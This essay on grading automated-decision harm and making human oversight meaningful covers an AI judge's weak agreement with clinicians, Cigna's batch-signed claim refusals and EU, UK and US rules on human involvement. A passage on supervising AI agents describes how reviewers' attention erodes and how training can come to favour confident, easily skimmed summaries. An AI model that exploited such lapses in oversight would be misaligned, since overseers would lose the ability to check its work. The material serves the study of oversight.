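Some people define severity as the harm an error does once it takes effect. On this view, a reviewer makes the harm less likely but no less serious, so review counts only toward likelihood. The severity grade then still reflects the worst outcome if the reviewer misses an error. This also avoids counting the same reviewer twice, once as a reason for fewer harmful errors and again as a reason for milder ones.

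Others reply that the harm often depends on how long the error lasts, as it did for the claimant who missed her rent, and that checks determine how long that is. They argue that giving every "stopped payment" the same grade leaves out the main difference between cases. Malgieri and Santos count duration as part of severity, and Canada's questionnaire includes a question about it.

Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks when a check acts. If it acts before the payment stops, it prevents the harm and so reduces likelihood. If it acts afterwards, it shortens the harm and so reduces severity. Suppose a wrongful stop costs a claimant h₁ = $20 if the agency corrects it within a week and h₂ = $500 otherwise. Let c be the share of wrong flags that a reviewer catches before payments stop, and d the share of the remaining errors that the agency corrects within a week. The expected harm from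 each wrong flag is

(1 − c) × (d × h₁ + (1 − d) × h₂).

| Safeguards | c | d | Expected harm per wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 0 | 0.1 | $452 |
| Appeals and a fast audit after payments stop | 0 | 0.8 | $116 |
| Appeals and a reviewer before payments stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | $90 |

An analyst can put a check under any heading without changing the expected harm, as long as the check is counted only once. But expected harm is an average. With the fast audit it is $116, though no claimant actually loses that amount and one in five still loses $500. Someone who wants to know how bad an error can get also needs the $500 figure.

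The choice of heading also matters when severity alone decides which safeguards an organisation must have. If the audit lowers the severity grade and the lower grade no longer requires an audit, the agency could abolish the audit and return to $452. When severity is used to set the required safeguards, it makes sense to grade it as if those safeguards were absent, even though the actual harm depends on them.

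### Grading before and after safeguards

One compromise is to grade a system twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. Risk managers call the results inherent and residual risk. The gap between them shows how much an organisation depends on its safeguards. A single grade hides this dependence, so a system that is safe only because one experienced official checks its output can look the same as one that could do little harm anyway.

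The first difficulty is deciding what "without safeguards" means. The benefits agency could reasonably leave its own reviewers out of the first grade, but it is less clear whether it should also leave out a legal right to appeal, which it can't abolish, or a landlord's willingness to wait for the rent. Michigan's claimants had a right to appeal, but many never received adequate notice of the accusations against them. A careful grader would therefore leave appeals out unless the agency could show that people used them in time.

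The second grade is only as reliable as the evidence for the safeguards. If the agency assumes that its reviewers catch 90% of the 3,500 wrong flags, it expects 350 wrongful stops a year. If they actually catch 20%, there are 2,800. The second grade would then understate wrongful stops by a factor of eight, even though it would look as precise as the first.

The organisation also has to decide which grade triggers its duties. Canada's scheme calculates a score before and after mitigation, but the lower one sets the level, so calculating both doesn't remove the circularity. It would be better to use the grade without safeguards to decide which safeguards a system must have, and the grade with them to decide whether it is safe enough to run. An agency that had not measured its reviewers' catch rate would have to count it as zero when calculating the second grade.

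Organisations would still benefit from good safeguards, because a system with strong safeguards could pass the second test when one with weak safeguards would have to stop. They might object that their duties stay the same however well they perform, but this prevents them from using a safeguard to escape the requirement to have it.

### Do graders agree?

All of these schemes depend on people, or programs standing in for them, judging the same case similarly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested this for medical harm. They gave AI systems the evidence from 300 hospital and teaching cases in stages, as doctors would have received it, and recorded what the systems decided at each stage. An AI judge then rated the potential harm of each decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), with 2 or 3 counting as potentially unsafe.

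To check the judge, three people with clinical backgrounds independently rated each of 1,372 decisions. The researchers took the middle rating, and a senior physician settled cases where the three were far apart. They compared the judge with this reference standard using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

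κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa between the judge and the reference standard was 0.54 on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe.

The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the reference standard. At those rates, the judge's ratings would match the reference standard half the time by chance (0.5 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.765 = 0.5). A kappa of 0.21 therefore means that they matched on about 60% of decisions. It also implies that the judge flagged roughly 72% of the decisions that were potentially unsafe under the reference standard, and 43% of the rest.

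The judge was stricter than the reference standard, but that explains only part of their disagreement. Its extra flags alone would have kept kappa below 0.5. It also missed more than a quarter of the decisions that the standard rated unsafe, so an organisation couldn't fix the disagreement just by raising the judge's threshold. The judge was a single mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the result doesn't show how well a stronger one would do.

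Human graders did not agree well either. In a separate pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors using the same evidence. Their agreement on whether each carried moderate or severe potential harm was 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for several raters. Kappa tends to be lower when cases are similar, and the audit had already identified all 50 cases as errors. Still, Chen and colleagues report that clinicians differed over which omissions mattered, how quickly a doctor should have acted, and where moderate harm becomes severe.

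Disagreement of this kind affects some schemes more than others. In FMEA, a grader who scores a failure 4, 5 and 5 instead of 3, 4 and 4 raises the risk priority number from 48 to 100, though each score differs by only one. In ARC, a single mistaken 3 is enough to put an agent in the top tier. If an agent deserves no 3s, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the twelve dimensions, the agent has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of ending up in the top tier, assuming the mistakes are independent.

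Small disagreements between graders often cancel out over the 65 questions in Canada's questionnaire, and they change the level only when the score is near a border between levels. But if all the graders are from the same department and want a lower level, their mistakes will tend to lower the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends that a team from several disciplines complete the questionnaire. A department could learn more by having a second team, with no stake in the project, grade the same system without seeing the first team's answers.

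## What a reviewer needs to change an outcome

Requiring a human to make or confirm a decision protects people only if that human can recognise a wrong output and do something about it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

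| Condition | What it means | At the invented benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | An official can cancel a flag, and the payment then continues |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | The official can see the claimant's documents and knows how the system goes wrong |
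| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it out | The official is alert enough to read the file properly |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | The official wants to find wrong flags, not just to clear the queue |

What a reviewer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing admissions software may need only the ability to disregard its recommendation and report problems.

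Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because they see it as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions. But an employer can supply competence more directly than self-control or good intentions. It can also supply authority, evidence from outside the system, time, and incentives that don't punish disagreement. One of these may help meet several conditions. For example, time pressure mostly limits what a reviewer can find out, but a reviewer with only a split second to override an output also lacks the power to do it.

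### Authority

A reviewer has authority if they can change the outcome and the change takes effect. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.

Managers can also stop reviewers from using a power they formally have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

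The benefits agency could make an official's decision on a flag final, so a manager could question it afterwards but not block it. The agency would also have to keep paying the claimant until the official decides.

### Evidence and competence

An official who sees only the flag and the wage record that triggered it can't discover that the record belongs to someone else. The agency has to give officials the claimant's documents and let them call employers.

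The EDPS considers it unsafe to assume, as organisations sometimes do, that a system will pass its hard cases to a person. It warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way for it to stop. A system can also give a wrong answer with a high score. If the benefits agency sent officials only the flags with middling scores, the officials might never see a claimant whose wage record belongs to someone else.

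Explanations only partly solve this problem. The EDPS warns that they tend to clarify routine decisions without showing which cases a system can't handle well, and can give users false confidence. "Recorded earnings exceed declared earnings" would accurately explain the flag, but it wouldn't help an official who had no reason to doubt the record.

Reviewers need to know both the subject and the system's typical mistakes. In the Basque Country, police used a tool to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner, and courts later adopted it to help judges. The EDPS reports that police and judges often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. It recommends that organisations train reviewers on real examples of system failures and tell them clearly when and how to intervene.

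Reviewers may need more skill than the staff who used to make the decisions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate. HMRC instead relied on temporary staff for its Child Benefit rollout.

### Time

If an official needs 20 minutes to read a file and check an outside source, reviewing the agency's 5,000 flags takes about 1,667 hours a year, slightly more than one person's work. At $45 an hour, that costs about $75,000. If the official catches 80% of the 3,500 wrong flags, the agency pays about $27 for each wrongful stop it prevents.

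The agency could probably handle that, but a sudden rise in flags would be harder. Checking all 23,794 of HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions at 20 minutes each would have taken about 7,900 hours, or 21 people working on nothing else for three months.

Managers can also do harm by turning an average into a limit. Most of the agency's wrong flags concern people with irregular earnings, whose files probably take longest to read. An official who had to stop after 20 minutes would cut short the reviews that matter most. A safer rule is to keep paying each claimant until someone has finished the review. A backlog then costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to hire staff or flag fewer claims.

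### Cigna's one-second reviews

The US health insurer Cigna had a much faster procedure called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it in 2023 using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna listed the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. Software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

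According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 100,000 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. At Cigna's average speed, one official could approve all 5,000 of the benefits agency's flags in an hour and 40 minutes.

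Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody misses out on care. It also rejected the claim that its doctors refuse requests without examining them, but declined to give details. In court, Cigna argued that the people suing it misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

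The procedure has an economic rationale. Cigna had often paid these claims because an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims were worth. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. If the list is medically sound, a doctor who reads every file may change few outcomes.

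But a list can't account for facts that appear only in a patient's file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. It refused again on appeal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, so later checks would have missed most errors.

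One case can't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and ProPublica could not determine how many claims PxDx approved. But if the reported times are right, the doctors had no practical chance of finding the errors, so their signatures were nominal sign-offs.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. A judge ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because they had not rebutted Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on their insurance claims (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the refused benefits, but let them amend their complaint (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The other challenges to PxDx could continue, and the ruling did not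 decide whether the procedure was lawful. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law.

Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed to file their arguments for a class action on October 29, 2026. The court has scheduled a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

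### Incentives

The EDPS also says that reviewers may not feel free to disagree. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation may fear the consequences if the recommendation later turns out to have been right. Performance targets can discourage disagreement too. Robodebt staff could in theory have stopped wrong debts, but the EDPS reports that management put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

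Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may leave outputs alone when they can't easily justify a change. Suppose the benefits agency requires a ten-minute report for each cancelled flag and none for an approval. An official who correctly cancelled all 3,500 wrong flags would spend 583 hours a year on reports, about a third more work than the reviews themselves. An official behind schedule could catch up by agreeing with the system.

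The agency could ask officials for a short reason whether they approve or cancel a flag, and stop setting targets for how many files they clear. It should also avoid giving reviewers a second job that conflicts with reviewing. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both correct unfair hiring recommendations and invite only the candidates who appear strongest.

### Attention and the wear of supervising

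Someone may have the authority, evidence and time to review a case and still be too bored or tired to do it well. To study how experts experience this kind of work, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. In each workshop, three people from psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

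Participants preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrate on borderline grades, or choose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The last approach may keep a reviewer motivated, but it could leave the hardest cases unchecked. They also wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other reviewers and the AI.

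Faas and colleagues linked these wishes to a model of good work that emphasises stimulation, mastery, agency, relationships and tolerable demands. Their study is useful for designing a reviewer's job, but it involved only 12 people in a short exercise, so it is weak evidence about what would help reviewers catch more errors over months of real work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. Users have to pursue their own goal, judge each step the agent proposes and foresee its side effects, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. After many requests for permission, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly.

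The problem can also affect later training. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, tired users may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training may then produce more of them. The benefits agency could create a similar loop by treating every flag an official approves as a confirmed overpayment. If officials missed 80% of the wrong flags, 2,800 correct claims would be labelled as overpaid in the next training file.

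*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from people supervising AI. For example, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the rest comes from users' own accounts and from studies of people who used AI to write or solve problems. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that supervision causes a lasting loss of skill.

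Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt to them as they did to search engines. Agents also take actions that the user must authorise, whereas a search engine returns results for the user to judge. Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because reviewers need the same declining abilities to use them.

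The danger probably depends on how often the system is wrong. An official at the benefits agency gets constant practice at catching errors, because seven flags in ten are mistakes. If only one flag in 50 were wrong, the official would spend about 16 hours approving correct flags for every error. The better system would do far less harm overall, but its remaining errors might be harder to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. They also want organisations to keep review separate from roles that benefit from approval. These measures take staff time. If officials spent a tenth of their hours deciding claims unaided, the agency would need about 1,850 hours instead of 1,667 to review its flags.

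### Are all four conditions necessary?

Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer is effective "if and only if" they meet all four conditions. But their supporting argument is for a weaker claim, that the conditions are usually necessary for a person to reliably reduce a risk, with several possible exceptions.

Two people can meet the conditions together even if neither meets them all alone. For example, a junior official may find an error but lack the power to correct it, and a manager who hasn't read the file may then correct it on the official's advice, so the claimant keeps her money. The conditions therefore seem necessary for the arrangement as a whole, but not for each person in it.

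A reviewer can also protect claimants without knowing anything about their cases. An official who cancelled every flag unread would prevent all 3,500 wrongful stops, but would also let 1,500 overpayments continue. Sterz and colleagues could answer that a good reviewer must also weigh other people's interests, which takes knowledge. If so, the share of wrong flags an official cancels is not enough to show that the official is effective.

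Good intentions may be the least necessary of the four. An official who cared only about a bonus for accurate decisions might read the files as carefully as one who cared about claimants. If wanting the bonus counts as intending to find errors, then "fitting intentions" requires little more than a reason to do the job well. This helps the agency, which can change incentives more easily than motives.

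Self-control is harder to do without. Sterz and colleagues count hitting a stop button by reflex as a split-second decision, so on their account even a person who does that has self-control.

The definition is also difficult to test, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient. Whenever a reviewer misses an error, someone can say afterwards that the reviewer didn't know enough. The conditions can help an agency find out why a review failed, but it still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

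### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Suppose an official at the benefits agency has two minutes per file and can see only the faulty wage database. She approves a decision that wrongly stops a claimant's benefits, the claimant loses her home, and the letter bears the official's name. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control. The official didn't know enough to prevent the error, so on their account she is not responsible for missing it, though the managers who set the two-minute limit may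 be.

*Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people see themselves. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. A claimant who sees only a signature may judge the signer differently from how the signer judges themselves.

A lack of control doesn't excuse everything a reviewer does. A doctor who falsely signs that she has reviewed a claim may be responsible for that statement even if she had no time to find the error. Responsibility can also be shared. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US crash investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design had not done enough to keep her attentive.

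Organisations can also benefit from a nominal reviewer before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague promises of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because they reassure the public without evidence that the person has any effect. The paper cites Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

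The EDPS recommends that investigators examine the whole arrangement for the causes of a failure, including the reviewer's tools, workload and procedures. The benefits agency could make this easier by recording what each official saw, how long they had and whether they could have cancelled the flag. A manager could use the same records to punish slow reviewers, so the agency would have to restrict who sees them and for what purpose.

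## What the law accepts as human involvement

Adding a reviewer can change an organisation's legal position as well as its decisions. Some laws on automated decisions apply only when no person takes a real part, so an organisation that meaningfully involves a person falls outside them. Other laws require a reviewer, and the question is then what that reviewer must be able to do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

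Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The National Law Review gives loss of income, refusal of credit and rejection of a job application as examples. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision and have a human look at it.

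If a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply. According to the National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise a refused applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

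The court set no figure for how much reliance is too much. Its ruling also concerned a score that one company passes to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an organisation that uses its own software to choose which cases to check. In 2024 the Dutch government asked its data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. The AP answered in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A member of parliament then asked whether the European reading was stricter than the AP's (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025).

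The invented benefits agency could reduce its legal risk by having a flag only send the file to an official, which affects the claimant much less than stopping her payment before any review. But if the official almost always follows the flag, the agency's position is close to the lender's in the SCHUFA case.

### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tried to make the test more concrete in its March draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which drew on existing guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of its staff. The draft quotes a complaint that precedents from the European and national courts are scarce.

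The final version appeared on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises its requirements under four headings:

- **People:** reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, and know enough about AI.
- **Technology:** the screen shows data in context and doesn't encourage automation bias.
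- **Process:** review happens at a suitable time, with a manageable workload and real authority to override.
- **Governance:** the organisation has written policies, trains its reviewers and monitors measures such as the override rate.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. An official at the benefits agency who only reopens the wage database does not meet it, however carefully she reads, because she considers no information that the system did not already have.

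A reviewer can intervene meaningfully without understanding the algorithm when the facts can be checked elsewhere. For example, an official can ring the employer and learn that a wage record belongs to someone else without knowing how the system weighed it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations that commented on the draft said meaningful intervention is impossible when an algorithm relies on data and processes that nobody can understand. That objection is too strong for cases like the wage record, but it is more convincing for a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, because the reviewer has no fact to look up.

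### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The AP handled it because Uber has its main European base in Amsterdam.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as a needless detour to raise a fare, or when ratings were too low. The AP found that persistently low ratings led to permanent removal, that no human assessed these decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. In its statement, which Paganini (2026) quotes in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the AP also said that Uber had since stopped the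 violations.

Uber disputes some of the facts, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said it had never automated permanent removals, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. Uber said it would appeal, and the National Law Review noted the following week that the decision was not yet final.

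Uber could win the argument about permanent removals and still lose the case, because the AP also objected to the temporary suspensions. A driver's right to challenge a suspension doesn't mean that anyone took part in the original decision. Uber may have a better argument that a brief suspension is not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though drivers can't earn through the app while suspended. Since the AP found no human involvement at all, the case gives other companies little guidance on how much review is enough.

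### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

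From 2 December 2027, these duties apply to Annex III uses such as recruitment, even when a human formally makes the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require anyone to review each decision. A supervisor at the benefits agency who can stop the system and properly examines 1,000 of its 5,000 flags might satisfy it. The other 4,000 decisions could still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation therefore has to check its arrangements against both laws.

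### The UK's new test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in early 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

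The UK now allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides four safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B sets stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that uses health data therefore has an extra reason to claim that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

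Article 22D allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could reject decisions but never looks at them, those decisions would appear not to count as entirely automated.

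#### Real and token involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, interprets the ordinary test in a draft guidance chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the human should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They also need training in the system's logic and limits, and must take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

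The ICO wants a human to review the decision about each person before it applies to them. An official at the benefits agency who confirms a stopped payment a week later is therefore too late. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as review either.

The table compares examples from this guidance and from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment.

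| Situation | What the human does | ICO's view |
|---|---|---|
| A clocking-in system flags an employee as often late | A manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning | Meaningful |
| A tool ranks job candidates by their interview answers | A recruiter weighs every candidate's score and answers, can also consult CVs, and decides on each | Meaningful |
| A tool marks candidates red, amber or green | A manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them | A rubber stamp for the reds |
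| A bank's system sets credit limits | Nobody looks unless a customer objects | None |

The manager in the red, amber and green example was trained to review all the scores. The written procedure was therefore sound, but the rejected candidates did not receive the review it required. Human involvement in the same hiring process can be real for successful candidates but only token for rejected ones.

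The lateness example is less convincing. The manager reviews the clocking-in data, but the ICO doesn't mention asking the employee for an explanation or checking whether the clock was right. If the clock is faulty, a careful manager could reach the same wrong conclusion as the system. The Dutch guidance deals with this problem more directly because it calls for reviewers to consider more than the information the algorithm used.

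The draft also excludes some simple rules from the definition of a decision. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the till only applies the shop's decision. That is sensible for payment cards, but the line could be hard to draw for fixed calculations such as Robodebt's income averaging. Officials designed that calculation, but it still produced a new conclusion about each person.

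#### What employers told the regulator

Most of the employers the ICO dealt with said their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using them to make solely automated decisions. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

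These findings cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Among businesses that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and it attributes the 1% figure to the humans who remain involved. But if other employers misjudge their reviewers as these recruiters did, the share of businesses using automated decision-making could be much higher.

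#### Is the UK guidance final?

The guidance was still a draft in the copies published up to the summer of 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, also from a law firm, expected the final version later in the year. The ICO will also use the guidance to develop a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO could still change its five criteria or its examples, but organisations can't wait for either document before complying, because the requirement for meaningful involvement is already in the Act.

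### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates how businesses use automated technology to make significant decisions about consumers. Its March 2024 draft rules (CPPA, 2024) would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor.

The final definition is narrower. It covers technology that makes a decision or replaces a human decision, and technology that substantially replaces human decision-making because the business uses its output without human involvement. Syrenis, a company that sells privacy software, quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

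If a qualified loan officer reads the whole file but gives most weight to a credit score, the 2024 draft would have covered the lender's system, but the final rule probably does not. The SCHUFA ruling supports covering it, because in that case the lender's heavy reliance on the score made the score a decision.

In *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog had welcomed the broader approach, warning that businesses could otherwise use humans to "greenlight" decisions without doing the work. Other commenters thought even the revised definition was too broad. The CPPA rejected their complaint in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, saying that its definitions were within its powers and designed to protect consumers' privacy.

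A business can also avoid some duties by letting people appeal to a human reviewer, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope*. The reviewer must be able to analyse the output, know how to interpret it and have authority to change the decision. This reviewer may be well qualified but sees only the cases that people appeal.

### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions at work, on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a word the law does not define, they must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

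The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows the human reviewer to corroborate the system's output with the data that produced it "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks and a system records her as idle. A reviewer could corroborate her dismissal by finding the same idle hours in the same scanner log. A colleague might have told the reviewer about the broken scanner, but the law doesn't require the reviewer to ask.

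An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, it included a duty to conduct an "independent investigation", which the final text leaves out. It also covered deactivation, the kind of decision for which the AP fined Uber. The main duties in the final law apply to discipline and dismissal, although the word "deactivation" still appears in a clause on enforcement.

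The law is stronger on the reviewer's authority. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. In a civil case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or did not primarily rely on the system. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

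### Arizona's HB 2175

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually before the insurer denies prior authorisation or denies a claim on the basis of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on any other source's recommendations, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. The law took effect on 1 July 2026.

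An earlier version of the Arizona bill would have banned insurers from using AI to deny claims that involve medical judgment. The summary of the signed law lists no such ban, so software can still flag claims for denial, but a doctor has to assess each one. The final wording also applies when the recommendation comes from a colleague or a simple list, which a ban on AI might have missed.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. That practice would be hard to reconcile with this law. A breach could be harder to prove if a doctor opened each file for a few seconds. Someone would have to show that she had not used her own judgment, and the summary mentions no minimum review time.

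### Comparing the tests

| Rule | Authority | Information | Competence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the Dutch guidance reads it | Real power to override | All relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm | Adequate knowledge of AI | At a suitable point in the process |
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO's draft reads it | Discretion and power to change the decision | The data and factors behind the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Before the decision applies to the person |
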